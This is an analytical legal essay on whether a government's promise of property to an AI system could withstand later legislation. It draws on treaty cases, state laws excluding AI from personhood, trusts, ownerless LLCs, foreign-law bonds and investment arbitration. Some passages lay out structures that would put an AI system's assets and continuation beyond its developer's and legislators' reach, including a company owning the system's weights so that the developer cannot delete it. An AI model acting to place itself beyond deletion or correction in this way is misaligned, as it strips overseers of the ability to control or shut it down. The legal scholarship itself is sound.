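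An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche required three quarters of their adult men to sign any agreement to give up reservation land. In 1892 federal commissioners negotiated a sale of land the government considered surplus, but they did not get enough valid signatures, and many Kiowa said interpreters had misled them. Congress changed the terms and approved the sale anyway in 1900. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued to stop it. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override the treaty by statute. It treated Congress's management of tribal property as a political matter and presumed that Congress had acted "in perfect good faith."

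The treaty's signature requirement was an attempt to bind Congress by procedure. The Court did not enforce it, although the Kiowa and Comanche had given up large territories in the same treaty. A clause requiring an AI system's consent before Congress could change the sample grant would have no stronger legal basis.

An 1868 treaty made a similar promise to the Sioux. It reserved the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for their "absolute and undisturbed use" and required three quarters of the adult men to approve any surrender of land. After prospectors found gold in the hills, Congress voted to end the food rations the Sioux had come to depend on unless they gave up the land. Only about 10 percent of the men signed, but Congress took the land in 1877.

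The Sioux could not sue for compensation until Congress passed a special act in 1920. The Court of Claims dismissed their case in 1942, and a later attempt failed partly because they had already lost. In 1978 Congress passed another act, allowing the Court of Claims to consider the claim again. The Supreme Court ruled for the Sioux in *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), by eight votes to one. In *Lone Wolf* it had presumed that Congress acted in good faith, but it declined to do so here. Since Congress had made no real effort in 1877 to give the Sioux the full value of their land, the government had taken their property and owed them just compensation.

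The award consisted of $17.1 million for the value in 1877 and simple interest at 5 percent a year, which brought the total to about $105 million. If the interest had compounded, the total would have been about $2.6 billion:

> 17.1 × 1.05¹⁰³ ≈ 2,600 (millions of dollars)

The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back and do not consider payment an adequate substitute. The award has grown to more than $1 billion in government accounts.

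The comparison shows that much depends on access to a court. The insurers could sue under a general law, while the Sioux needed Congress's permission to sue and needed it again to win. The comparison also suggests that a government can protect its credit with investors while breaking promises to other people. In 1869 Congress pledged to repay its war bonds in coin or the equivalent, and in 1879 it resumed gold payments. Congress took the Black Hills between those dates. Investors could demand higher interest if the government mistreated them, but the Sioux had no comparable way to penalize it for breaking the treaty.

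The comparison fails in several respects. The Sioux were a nation defending land they already held, and Congress used hunger to make them surrender it. An AI system would be asking Congress to respect a benefit Congress had created. The Court in *Lone Wolf* also relied on the government's claim to be the guardian of tribal peoples, and no such doctrine applies to ordinary contractors. An AI system might have more bargaining power than the Sioux had if the government still wanted its work, or if companies with money and lobbyists depended on the same promise. It could also have a weaker position, because courts at least recognized that tribes could hold treaty rights.

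### A sample grant from Congress

These predictions are again inferences, and they assume that the AI system can sue.

If Congress seized the $100 million holding and declared the year 0 agreement void to save money, the declaration would be unconstitutional under *Lynch*, and the AI system would still have a valid claim. But Congress could instead leave the agreement alone and bar courts from hearing any claim based on it. For property that the system already held, such as corporate bonds, a court might then follow the Arlington case and order officials to return the bonds, because no compensation would be available. Federal bonds would not offer this protection, because Congress could stop paying on them.

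The levy is easier for Congress to protect. A general statute already forbids most lawsuits to stop the collection of a federal tax, so the AI system would normally have to pay first and seek a refund later. Congress could then bar courts from hearing claims for refunds and damages arising from this levy. Or it could let the case proceed but bar the Judgment Fund from paying, so the system could win a judgment but not receive the money. Parliament would need neither method, because it can cancel the debt itself, as it did with Burmah Oil's claim.

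An exclusion law would let the government use Hughes's reasoning about gold as well as the "paramount power" exception. If AI systems could no longer lawfully own or use computing contracts, the government might argue that the contracts had become worthless to the system holding them, so losing them caused no damage. A court could refuse to extend Hughes's reasoning to a law that destroyed the promised benefit, because *Perry* involved a currency rule that applied to everyone. A clause promising the holding's market value as of a date before the law passed would answer the government's argument.

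A drafter could also include a standing appropriation in the act of year 0, so that payment would continue unless Congress passed a law to stop it. Congress could still default, but only by an open vote, and members might hesitate if investors saw the default as a threat to other federal debts. The government owes more than $35 trillion, so an increase of 0.01 percentage points in its average interest rate would eventually cost about $3.5 billion a year, or 35 times the value of the sample grant. But if investors regarded AI systems as a special case, refusing to pay would cost the government very little.

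## Whether an AI system can hold a promise against a state

Every protection discussed so far requires a holder who can own property and go to court. People and companies can do both, but an AI system could do so only if a statute gave it the capacity. A hostile legislature could then repeal the AI system's capacity to own property without changing the law of property or contract, a risk that bondholders never faced.

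*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person. The law recognizes human beings as persons because of what they are. It creates "fictional" persons, such as corporations, and a legal body that can create them can also end them. Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights does not depend on the systems' nature, so a statute based on it would create a fictional person whose personhood would last only as long as the statute.

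According to Alexander and colleagues, the law currently treats AI systems as objects wherever it has settled the matter. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) notes one supposed exception. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen, but it never released any documents to support the claim. In 2025 a US appeals court held that an AI system cannot be an author under federal copyright law, partly because a copyright belongs first to the author and a machine cannot own property.

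### Laws that exclude AI systems

Idaho passed the first exclusion law in March 2022. It provides that artificial intelligence, "environmental elements," nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho." The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, was mainly worried about rights for animals and nature. According to Liebman, Nichols's first draft covered all "animals" and made no exception for companies, so it might have denied personhood to human beings and corporations too. The final version exempts companies and other bodies that Idaho law recognized before July 1, 2022. Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023) shows that the law is in a chapter of the civil procedure code called "Parties to Actions," so it bears directly on who can sue.

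Under the Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" an AI system. Legal personhood means the rights and obligations of an individual, or of "a person other than an individual," so the ban covers corporate-style rights as well as human ones. One state senator suggested that Utah could still give the Great Salt Lake some rights without calling it a person. A drafter might likewise try to give an AI system the right to own property without calling it a person, but a court could decide that the law forbids granting that right.

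The other two enacted laws are definitions. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, passed in 2023, excludes AI systems from the word "person" in the state's code. An earlier draft would also have denied personhood to new corporations. Tennessee's law took effect on April 23, 2026, according to the law firm Orrick. Its sponsors had also wanted to exclude AI systems from "life" and "natural person," but the official summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) mentions only "person."

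The AI Frontiers commentary *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (September 2026) counted bills in 12 states since 2022 and four enacted laws, and called all of them bans on AI personhood. The wording of the laws supports counting only two as bans and the other two as definitions. Liebman leaves North Dakota out of his count because its law only guides the reading of other statutes.

The number of enacted laws had apparently not changed by late 2026, but several states have considered stricter ones. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin declared AI systems "non-sentient entities" and would have barred them from owning property, marrying or holding corporate office. Oklahoma legislators have also considered a ban. Thad Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, chairs the committee that handles the state's AI legislation. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*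 reports that he considered none of the committee's eight AI bills ready for a vote, with a deadline in mid-December.

Kentucky may be the next state to confirm by law that AI systems are not persons. Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative, is proposing a law that legislators could take up in 2027 (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). It would also stop people from escaping criminal responsibility because they used AI to commit a crime (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). The votes in Idaho and Utah split largely along party lines, with Republicans in favor. Camuel's proposal and Tennessee's House vote of 93 to 2, in which most Democrats must have voted in favor, suggest that the idea now appeals to some Democrats.

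These are all ordinary statutes, or would be if passed. Utah's definition of a governmental entity includes "the Legislature," so the 2024 legislature tried to bar its successors from granting AI personhood. Under the rule the Supreme Court applied to Rock Creek Park, that part of the law cannot bind them. A later Utah legislature could grant property rights to AI systems by a simple majority, preferably stating that the 2024 law does not apply. Meanwhile, the law restrains courts, agencies and cities. According to AI Frontiers, its main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI personhood on their own.

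Opponents of AI rights therefore have the same difficulty binding future legislatures as supporters do. But a legislature that repeals a grant of rights may owe compensation to an AI system that has paid for its property. It would probably owe nothing for repealing an exclusion law, because no one owns a right to keep AI systems from owning property.

No court has decided whether these laws are constitutional. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). A judge dismissed the suit that May because it did not present a dispute the court could decide. An AI system that had just lost $100 million would have a much more concrete injury, but it would still have to persuade a court to hear its case.

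### Capacity to sue and the constitutional "person"

A statute could give an AI system access to the courts. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued over the US Navy's sonar in the name of the world's whales and dolphins. The federal appeals court saw nothing in the Constitution to prevent Congress from authorizing suits by animals, as it does suits by companies, but found that the statutes at issue did not authorize them.

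If Congress did not address the point, a state's exclusion law might matter even in federal court. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the capacity of a party to sue, if it is neither an individual nor a corporation, usually depends on the law of the state where the court sits. A federal judge in Idaho might therefore have to apply Idaho's exclusion law to an AI system.

Constitutional protection would be more valuable than statutory protection, because a legislature cannot repeal the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive any "person" of property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Courts extended both amendments to corporations in the late nineteenth century, though neither mentions them.

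In 1879 the Supreme Court wrote that Congress could not deprive "persons or corporations" of property without due process. Three years later, in a railroad's tax case in a California federal court, Justice Stephen Field reasoned that people keep the Constitution's protection when they pool their property in a corporation, so a court should look through the corporation to the people behind it. Before the argument in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that all the justices thought the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection covered corporations. The court reporter printed his remark above the opinion, which decided the case on other grounds.

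The Supreme Court gave its reason in 1888, describing corporations as "merely associations of individuals united for a special purpose." In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), a religious freedom case, it similarly wrote that the law extends rights to corporations to protect their shareholders, officers and employees.

This reasoning is little help to an AI system, which is not an association of people. A court that looked behind the system might find the company that built it, which would have its own claim and interests. A lawyer could argue instead that corporations show how flexible the word "person" is, and that an entity able to own property and pay taxes needs protection from arbitrary seizure. The argument is coherent, but to accept it, a court would have to go beyond every reason the Supreme Court has given for protecting corporations.

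A statute alone could not make an AI system a constitutional person. Legislatures can define "person" for their own statutes, but the Supreme Court held in *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997) that Congress cannot change the meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment by ordinary legislation. A statute could still help indirectly, because ordinary law determines who owns what, and judges might find it easier to protect an AI system that had lawfully owned property, signed contracts and appeared in court for years. A statute that excludes AI systems from personhood could not settle the constitutional question either. Utah's applies only to rights "under the laws of this state."

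An AI system might also rely on the Fifth Amendment. Its due process clause protects a "person," but the next clause requires compensation when the government takes "private property," with no mention of who must own it. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied that clause to land owned by a Texas city, although a city is not a private owner in the usual sense. An AI system could therefore argue that it needs to show only that it had property, not that it is a person. The argument is weaker against a state than against Congress, because the duty to compensate binds the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects persons.

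Someone who is undoubtedly a person under the Constitution may still be legally unable to own a particular kind of property. In 1921, Washington State barred most foreigners who had not declared an intention to become citizens from owning or leasing land. The ban fell heavily on Japanese immigrants because federal law did not let them become citizens. In *Terrace v. Thompson* (1923), the Supreme Court accepted that the Fourteenth Amendment protected foreigners but still upheld the ban. Because the case concerned a proposed five-year lease, not land a foreigner already owned, it better supports limiting future purchases than taking existing holdings. Washington's voters ended the ban in 1966.

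### A church that Congress dissolved

The closest precedent for an exclusion law aimed at an existing owner is *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints v. United States* (1890). In the 1850s Utah Territory's legislature confirmed a charter that allowed the church to hold property. In 1862 Congress barred religious corporations in the territories from holding more than $50,000 in real estate but protected their existing rights. In 1887, as part of its campaign against polygamy, Congress dissolved the corporation and directed the attorney general to recover real estate held in violation of the 1862 limit. A court-appointed receiver took control of the church's property.

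The Supreme Court upheld the dissolution by six votes to three. Justice Joseph Bradley reasoned that Congress had full power over the territories and could repeal a territorial charter like any other territorial law. The Contracts Clause, which had saved Dartmouth College's charter, did not apply.

Bradley then had to decide who owned the property of a corporation that no longer existed. The church had no shareholders to receive it, and its donors had given their money for religious and charitable purposes. Bradley reasoned that the government could therefore redirect the property to other, lawful charitable purposes. Chief Justice Melville Fuller objected that Congress could punish polygamy but could not confiscate property on the ground that its owners might have committed crimes.

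The church renounced plural marriage a few months after the ruling. Congress returned the church's remaining personal property in 1893 and its real estate in 1896, so the church recovered these assets through politics after losing in court.

### The exclusion law of year 6

No court has ruled on an exclusion law that stripped an AI system of property. If the act of year 6 declares that AI systems cannot own property, the church case suggests that the sample grant could fail in two stages. Congress would first end the system's legal capacity, which it could do because it had created that capacity by statute. A court would then decide who owned the $100 million holding. Like the church, the AI system has no shareholders, so the Treasury could claim that the holding had no owner.

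The AI system's former owner might also claim the holding, like the company in Salib's cryptocurrency wallet example. If the exclusion law restored that default, the developer could receive $100 million in bonds and contracts, giving it a strong reason to lobby for the law.

The AI system would have several answers. Bradley relied on rules about charitable gifts, but the system had earned its holding by delivering a drug design. Congress had given the church 25 years' notice of the limit on real estate, and Congress could not have used its power over territories in the same way against property in a state. A state legislature would also have to satisfy the Contracts Clause. These differences are substantial, and a modern court might well refuse to let a legislature avoid paying for property by abolishing its owner, but the AI system could make these arguments only if a court allowed it to.

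The church could contest its dissolution because the government had sued it. An AI system might have a similar opportunity if the state had to sue to collect its bonds. If the exclusion law instead ordered the bank holding them to transfer them to the state, the system would have to bring the case itself, and it would already have lost the capacity to sue.

A drafter could reduce this danger by naming a human or a company in year 0 to receive the holding, and any damages, if the AI system lost its capacity. The drafter could also avoid giving the claim to the AI system at all.

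### A human trustee

In a trust, one party holds property for another's benefit or for a stated purpose. The state could sign the agreement with a human trustee, who would own the bonds and computing contracts and would have to use them for the AI system. The trustee would hold the claim against the state, could sue in their own name, and would undoubtedly be a "person" under the Constitution.

An ordinary private trust needs a beneficiary who can own property, so an AI system would not currently qualify. Many US states also allow trusts for a purpose, such as keeping a particular AI system supplied with processing time. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, a court generally enforces such a trust for at most 21 years, while the sample grant requires 30. Delaware sets no time limit on these trusts.

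The trust agreement should also say who gets the property if the purpose becomes unlawful. Otherwise the property usually returns to whoever put it into the trust. If the state had supplied the bonds directly, an exclusion law might send them back to the state.

A hostile legislature would have to stop people from holding property for AI systems. Washington's 1921 act did this for land by forbidding anyone to hold it for the excluded foreigners. The church's leaders moved some property to trustees and local church associations before the act of 1887 took effect, but the government's receiver pursued those transfers and recovered part of the property. A trust created in year 0 would look less like evasion, and the trustee could challenge the new law as a breach of the trustee's own contract.

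The AI system would still have to rely on the trustee, who might sell the contracts or settle with the government too cheaply. Suppose the chance of a serious betrayal is 1 percent a year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one is about 26 percent:

> 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

An independent enforcer with the right to sue the trustee would reduce the risk, but the AI system would then have to rely on the enforcer as well.

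### A company run by an AI system

A company already has the legal capacities and protections that the AI system lacks, such as the ability to own property and sue, and established protection as a constitutional person. If the state signed the agreement with a company whose internal rules required it to follow the AI system's decisions, the company would hold the claim. The company could also own the system's weights and computers, which would prevent the developer from deleting the system. The legal person would still be the company. Alexander and colleagues describe protected rivers in a similar way, with the legal person being an organization that has rights concerning the river.

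Ordinary companies have human or corporate owners, who could change the rules or dissolve the company. In articles published in 2014 and 2015, the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way to create a company without owners. A person sets up a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can largely write their own rules in an operating agreement. This agreement directs the company to act as an AI system decides. The founder then leaves, and the company continues with no members. Under a widely used model statute, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override this rule.

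Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied in 2018 that LLC statutes assume a company will have members, and that courts would not let a loophole give software a legal status no legislature had considered. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought Bayern's method could work and found it alarming. Criminals could use such companies, and states that compete for company registrations would be slow to stop them. Scherer's reading seems safer for someone planning to hold $100 million for 30 years, since one ruling against the company could dissolve it.

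Bayern's method removes the humans who could betray the AI system, but it would also weaken the company's claim to constitutional protection. Courts gave corporations that protection for the sake of the people behind them, and a company with no members has no such people.

The exclusion laws already passed leave most of this route open. AI Frontiers notes that they do not address whether an entity that is not a person can run a company. The 2025 draft of Tennessee's law, reproduced in LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025), defines "person" to include corporations and exclude AI systems. Idaho's exception for entities recognized before July 2022 is harder to interpret, because it could cover either the particular companies that existed then or all the kinds of company that state law allowed.

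A hostile legislature could require human control of every company without abolishing companies. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) includes this requirement among its recommendations. Sponsors of a Tennessee bill have already cited companies that appointed AI systems as chief executives (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). A legislature might also restrict AI-run companies to protect the people they harm. Claudio Zucca warns that owners could divide risky activities among many such entities, each with too little money to pay for the harm it caused, and he proposes combining the liability of entities under common control (summarized in Solum, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

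If the law required humans to control the company, the company would keep its property and its claim against the state. The AI system would lose its power to direct that property or that claim, and would depend on the new human managers to keep it running.

### A foundation

A foundation is usually a nonprofit corporation with a board and no shareholders. It would itself hold the claim against the state, and its charter could commit it to supporting the AI system. No owner could sell the foundation for profit, but the system would depend on the board to follow the charter.

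It would also have to trust the state. In the United States, a state's attorney general normally supervises charities and can sue their directors, so the government that broke the promise might also oversee the organization trying to enforce it. A foundation that served only one AI system might not count as a charity at all. If it did, a legislature that wanted to end the foundation's support for the system could amend nonprofit law or use its reserved power over the charter. If the foundation were dissolved, its assets would probably go to another charity because, as in the church case, there would be no shareholders to receive them.

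Combining a trust with a company would avoid that problem. The clothing company Patagonia used a similar structure in 2022, when its founder's family transferred the voting shares to a trust set up to preserve the company's purpose. For the sample grant, a purpose trust could own all the shares of a company that held the agreement with the state, and the AI system would advise or manage the company. If the legislature dissolved the company, its assets would go to a human trustee as shareholder. To keep the assets from being used for the AI system, the legislature would also have to ban the trust or seize the assets, and the trustee could challenge either law in court.

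## Promises that rest on foreign or international law

A legislature can rewrite its own country's laws and close its courts, but not another country's. The government of year 0 could use this limit to protect the sample grant by choosing a foreign law for the agreement, sending disputes to a foreign court or an arbitrator, keeping the assets in a foreign bank, or giving the holder rights under a treaty. Governments and investors have tested all of these arrangements, and the clearest comparison comes from Greece.

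### Greek bonds under two laws

In early 2012 Greece could not repay its debts, and it asked private investors to exchange about €206 billion of bonds. For every €100 of old bonds, an investor would get new securities with a face value of €46.50.

Greek law governed about €177 billion of the old bonds. These bonds had no clause that let a majority of holders bind the rest, so any investor could refuse the exchange and demand full payment. In February the Greek parliament added such a clause by statute. The exchange would bind everyone if holders of at least half the bonds voted and two thirds of the amount voted favored it. Holders of about 86 percent accepted, and Greece imposed the exchange on the others.

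The Greek statute could not rewrite the foreign-law bonds, most of which were governed by English law. Their contracts already had voting clauses, but each issue voted separately, so an investor could block the exchange of one issue by buying enough of it. Investors kept about €6.4 billion out of the exchange, and Greece paid them in full as the bonds came due. An investor with €100 million in Greek-law bonds received €46.5 million in new securities, while one who held out with the same amount in English-law bonds could collect the full €100 million.

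English courts had dealt with a similar Greek law half a century earlier. A Greek bank had guaranteed sterling bonds under English law and then merged into a new bank, and Greece retroactively freed the new bank from the guarantee. In *Adams v National Bank of Greece and Athens* (1960), the House of Lords held that the new bank still had to pay, because only the law that governs a debt can cancel it, and English law governed the guarantee.

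Investors value this protection mainly when they expect to need it. In *Foreign-Law Bonds* (2018), the economists Marcos Chamon, Julian Schumacher and Christoph Trebesch used prices from 2006 to 2013 to compare bonds that euro-area governments had issued under domestic and foreign law. The foreign-law bonds had significantly lower yields when a government was in distress, and the gap grew as default became more likely. An AI system might therefore see little value in a foreign-law clause under a friendly government in year 0, but value one highly by year 5, when it could no longer get it.

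Greece could afford to pay the holdouts because they held a small part of its debt. If English law had governed all the bonds, Greece would still have been short of money. A foreign judgment can also be hard to collect. Investors who refused to settle after Argentina's 2001 default won judgments in New York but spent years looking for assets to seize. A judge then barred Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid the holdouts. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 and paid the holdouts about $9.3 billion in 2016, after a change of government.

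### Stabilization clauses

A government that signs an oil or mining deal usually insists that its own law govern the contract, which exposes the investor to changes made by its legislature. In return, investors often ask for a stabilization clause, in which the state promises that later changes in its law will not apply to the investment, or that it will compensate the investor for them. Older clauses typically froze the law as it stood when the parties signed. Many newer ones let the state change the law but require it to restore the investor's expected profits, for example by cutting a royalty to offset a new tax. Under the contract, disputes normally go to arbitrators abroad, because a domestic court might have to apply the statute the investor objects to.

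Libya's oil concessions provided that their terms could change only by mutual consent. In 1973 and 1974 Libya nationalized the concessions of two American companies. The arbitrator in the resulting dispute, René-Jean Dupuy, held in 1977 that a sovereign state can bind itself to a foreign company under international law, and he ordered Libya to restore the concessions. Libya did not restore them, but it settled by delivering oil worth $152 million.

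Five years later, a tribunal read a similar promise more narrowly. Kuwait had given the oil company Aminoil a 60-year concession in 1948 and promised not to annul it by legislation, but took over the concession in 1977. Most of the arbitrators thought a state could give up its power to nationalize only if it did so expressly and for a fairly limited period, which this clause did not do. Kuwait still had to pay about $180 million in compensation. The reasoning resembles the unmistakability doctrine, although American law did not apply. A 30-year promise that expressly rules out nationalization would be safer than Aminoil's clause.

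Ghana's dispute with the oil company Tullow shows that a tax promise can fail even when foreign arbitrators hear the dispute. Aceris Law's *Tullow Ghana v. Ghana* (2026) explains that Tullow's contracts limited the taxes Ghana could impose but allowed an income tax of 35 percent. After damage to a production ship, insurers paid Tullow's parent company about $562 million. Ghana's tax authority claimed $393.1 million in tax and penalties from the Ghanaian subsidiary, which matches 35 percent of the insurance money plus an equal penalty. The subsidiary argued that the money belonged to its parent. In September 2026 a tribunal seated in London accepted that it could hear the case but deferred to the tax authority's judgment and found no breach.

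A hostile government might avoid the name "special levy" and instead have its tax officials reassess the AI system's income under ordinary rules. The agreement should therefore let the arbitrators decide for themselves how much tax is due.

### Peru's contract-laws

Peru also protects some investors in its own courts. Article 62 of its 1993 constitution lets the state offer guarantees through "contract-laws," which later legislation cannot modify. Investors sign legal stability agreements, usually for ten years, that fix matters such as their income tax rules. If Congress later raises the tax, the increase applies to everyone else, but the investor keeps the old rules.

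Peru's Constitutional Tribunal confirmed the effect of article 62 in 2003, after members of Congress challenged the legislation behind the privatized telephone company's contracts. Courts have been less generous about what a particular agreement covers. The copper company Cerro Verde signed a 15-year stability agreement in 1998, and Peru introduced a mining royalty in 2004. Cerro Verde claimed the agreement protected its whole mine. The tax authority replied that it covered only the project described at signing, not a large processing plant built later. Peru's Supreme Court sided with the tax authority in 2017, and an arbitral tribunal rejected a treaty claim by the company's American owner in 2024.

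Colombia sold investors similar contracts under a 2005 statute, for a fee of about 1 percent of the investment, but it had no equivalent of Peru's article 62. In 2006 its Constitutional Court upheld the statute on the understanding that Congress kept its full power to change the protected rules and investors kept any right to sue over the change. A law that conflicts with one of Peru's agreements is therefore invalid to that extent, whereas Colombia's agreements could at most require the government to pay the investor. Calling the sample grant a contract-law would have no effect in a country whose constitution does not recognize contract-laws.

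Peru's protection also lasts only as long as article 62 of its constitution does. Under the 1993 text, Congress can amend the constitution by an absolute majority followed by a referendum, or by two-thirds votes in two successive sessions.

### Investment treaties

An investment treaty lets investors from one country bring claims against another country's government before arbitrators. A typical treaty forbids a state from expropriating an investment without compensation and requires "fair and equitable treatment," which can protect investors' expectations that the state deliberately created. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. More than 150 countries have agreed to treat ICSID tribunals' money awards like final judgments of their own courts, but a state's embassies and most of its other public property remain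 immune from seizure.

Tribunals usually award damages and leave the offending law in force, so these treaties bind governments mainly by making them pay for breaches. Tribunals also commonly award compound interest, which would remove most of what Congress could gain by delaying payment on a domestic contract claim.

A government can withdraw from a treaty, but many treaties have a sunset clause that protects existing investments for another 10 to 20 years. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in January 2016 and must protect investments made before then until 2036. The British oil company Rockhopper brought its claim over an offshore drilling ban in 2017, after Italy had left, and won about €190 million in 2022. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 for reasons concerning one of the arbitrators, not the sunset clause.

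The countries that made a treaty can end it together. In 2020, 23 members of the European Union agreed to terminate the investment treaties between them, including the sunset clauses. An investor relies on a promise between two governments, and both may later want to end it.

### Honduras Próspera

Honduras made an unusually long promise of legal stability. In 2013 it changed its constitution and passed a statute to create semi-autonomous economic zones, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs, and its Supreme Court upheld them the following year. An American company, Honduras Próspera, developed one on the island of Roatán. *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the company's main pleading, argues that the state guaranteed 50 years of legal stability through its legislation and an agreement signed in March 2021.

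Later that year Hondurans elected a president who had promised to abolish the zones. Congress repealed the statute in April 2022 but never finished repealing the constitutional provisions. In 2024 the Supreme Court declared the whole framework unconstitutional from the beginning. Honduras Próspera alleges that the government had filled the court with its supporters. Whether or not that is true, placing the zones in the constitution did not protect them when the court reversed its position.

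The company had already brought a claim at ICSID under a trade agreement between the United States, Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. It argues that Honduras defeated its legitimate expectations and, if its rights no longer exist, that Honduras expropriated them. It also relies on the agreement's requirement that Honduras treat American investors no worse than those from other countries, because it says a treaty between Honduras and Kuwait entitles Kuwaiti investors to 50 years of stability.

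The company originally claimed as much as $10.8 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's annual economic output. It now wants its legal position restored or, failing that, $1.63 billion, according to *Island City Investors Want Honduras To ‘See Reason’ Or Pay $1.63 Billion* (Mealey's, 2026).

Honduras has tried to stop the case early. Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025) reports that the tribunal did not require the company to go through Honduran courts first. Honduras then argued that its essential security interests put the dispute beyond the tribunal's power, and that the zone had never complied with Honduran law. Transnational Dispute Management's *Honduras Próspera Inc., St. John’s Bay Development Company LLC, and Próspera Arbitration* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the tribunal refused to decide these objections separately,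 reasoning that they overlapped with the main dispute or would not end it.

Honduras also left ICSID in August 2024, but withdrawing does not cancel consent a state has already given. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* reports that existing cases continued and that another investor registered a new one in May 2025. Despite objections from Indigenous and human rights groups, described in IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026), a new president signed the ICSID Convention again in March 2026. Honduras was due to rejoin that August. An arbitration lawyer quoted by El Heraldo expected a ruling on Próspera's claim in 2028.

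So far the company has won no money, but its claim has survived the repeal, the Supreme Court's ruling and the withdrawal from ICSID. By its own account, the zone was still operating in October 2025.

### Zeph v. Australia

Clive Palmer used an investment treaty to challenge the 2020 Western Australian act that had cancelled Mineralogy's arbitral awards. Such treaties protect foreign investors, so he brought the claim through Zeph, a Singaporean company he controlled. Zeph demanded A$300 billion, about ten times the reported value of the claims the act had blocked.

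Mineralogy's group set up Zeph in January 2019, more than six years into the dispute with the state. Zeph began with a single share worth one Singapore dollar. Eight days later it issued about six million new shares in exchange for all of Mineralogy. The trade agreement between Australia, New Zealand and Southeast Asian countries protects a "natural or juridical person" that has made an investment. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2025) distinguishes making an investment from merely owning one. Making one requires committing resources, which can be money, technology, know-how, services or labor.

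Zeph had committed nothing, because its shares were worthless until it received Mineralogy in exchange for them, and it could not show that it had managed Mineralogy or reinvested profits of its own. In September 2025 the tribunal unanimously dismissed the claim. It ordered Zeph to pay Australia's costs of A$13.6 million, according to *International Tribunal rejects Clive Palmer's claim against Australia*, by Australia's attorney-general, Rowland. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which had jurisdiction because the arbitration was based in Geneva, upheld the award in June 2026.

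Clyde & Co's *Zeph v Australia* (2026) points out that the claim failed before the tribunal reached the question of expropriation. Nobody has therefore decided whether a real foreign investor could have won compensation for the 2020 act. Zeph's three other claims, which concern coal projects and total A$120 billion, were still pending in August 2026, according to *Swiss court decision against Clive Palmer’s first ISDS case now published*, a statement by AFTINET, which campaigns against this kind of arbitration.

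### The European Convention on Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights protects people and companies against their own governments too. It binds 46 countries, including the UK, and has a court in Strasbourg. Under its property guarantee, "every natural or legal person is entitled to the peaceful enjoyment of his possessions." A state may take property in the public interest and may enforce tax laws, but it must fairly balance the interests of the public and the owner. Taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value normally fails that test.

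The Strasbourg court has ruled on an act much like Western Australia's. Greece's military government had signed a contract for an oil refinery, and the elected government that followed ended the contract. The builder won an arbitral award in 1984. While Greece was challenging the award in court, its parliament passed a statute declaring the award void. In *Stran Greek Refineries and Stratis Andreadis v. Greece* (1994), the Strasbourg court found that Greece had violated the property guarantee and the right to a fair hearing. It ordered Greece to pay the award, mostly made up of about $16 million, with interest.

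The court allowed Greece much more freedom in the 2012 debt crisis. More than 6,000 individual bondholders complained that the retroactive voting clause had taken their property. In *Mamatas and Others v. Greece* (2016), the court agreed that Greece had interfered with their possessions but found the interference proportionate, given the danger of economic collapse. The guarantee is therefore more useful to a creditor whom a government singles out than to creditors of a government that cannot pay its debts.

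UK courts apply the Convention through the Human Rights Act 1998. They must interpret other statutes consistently with the Convention where possible. If that is impossible, a higher court may issue a declaration of incompatibility, which leaves the statute in force and awards no damages. Ministers can then ask Parliament to change the law, or do nothing. The owner can then apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which can award compensation that the UK is bound by treaty to pay.

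Parliament usually responds to these declarations, but it can be slow. The Strasbourg court ruled against the UK's ban on voting by prisoners in 2005, and the government took about 12 years to propose the modest changes that settled the matter. The oil companies that lost their claims under the War Damage Act 1965 could not even complain to Strasbourg. The UK first let individuals take complaints there in January 1966, more than seven months after the act became law, and applicants had only six months to complain.

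Courts can refuse to apply acts of the Scottish and Welsh parliaments that violate the Convention, because the UK Parliament gave those bodies no power to violate it. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court blocked a Welsh bill that would have made insurers pay hospital costs for asbestos victims, partly because it would have retroactively changed the insurers' contracts. If Scotland made the sample grant and later seized the holding without payment, a court could refuse to apply the act authorizing the seizure.

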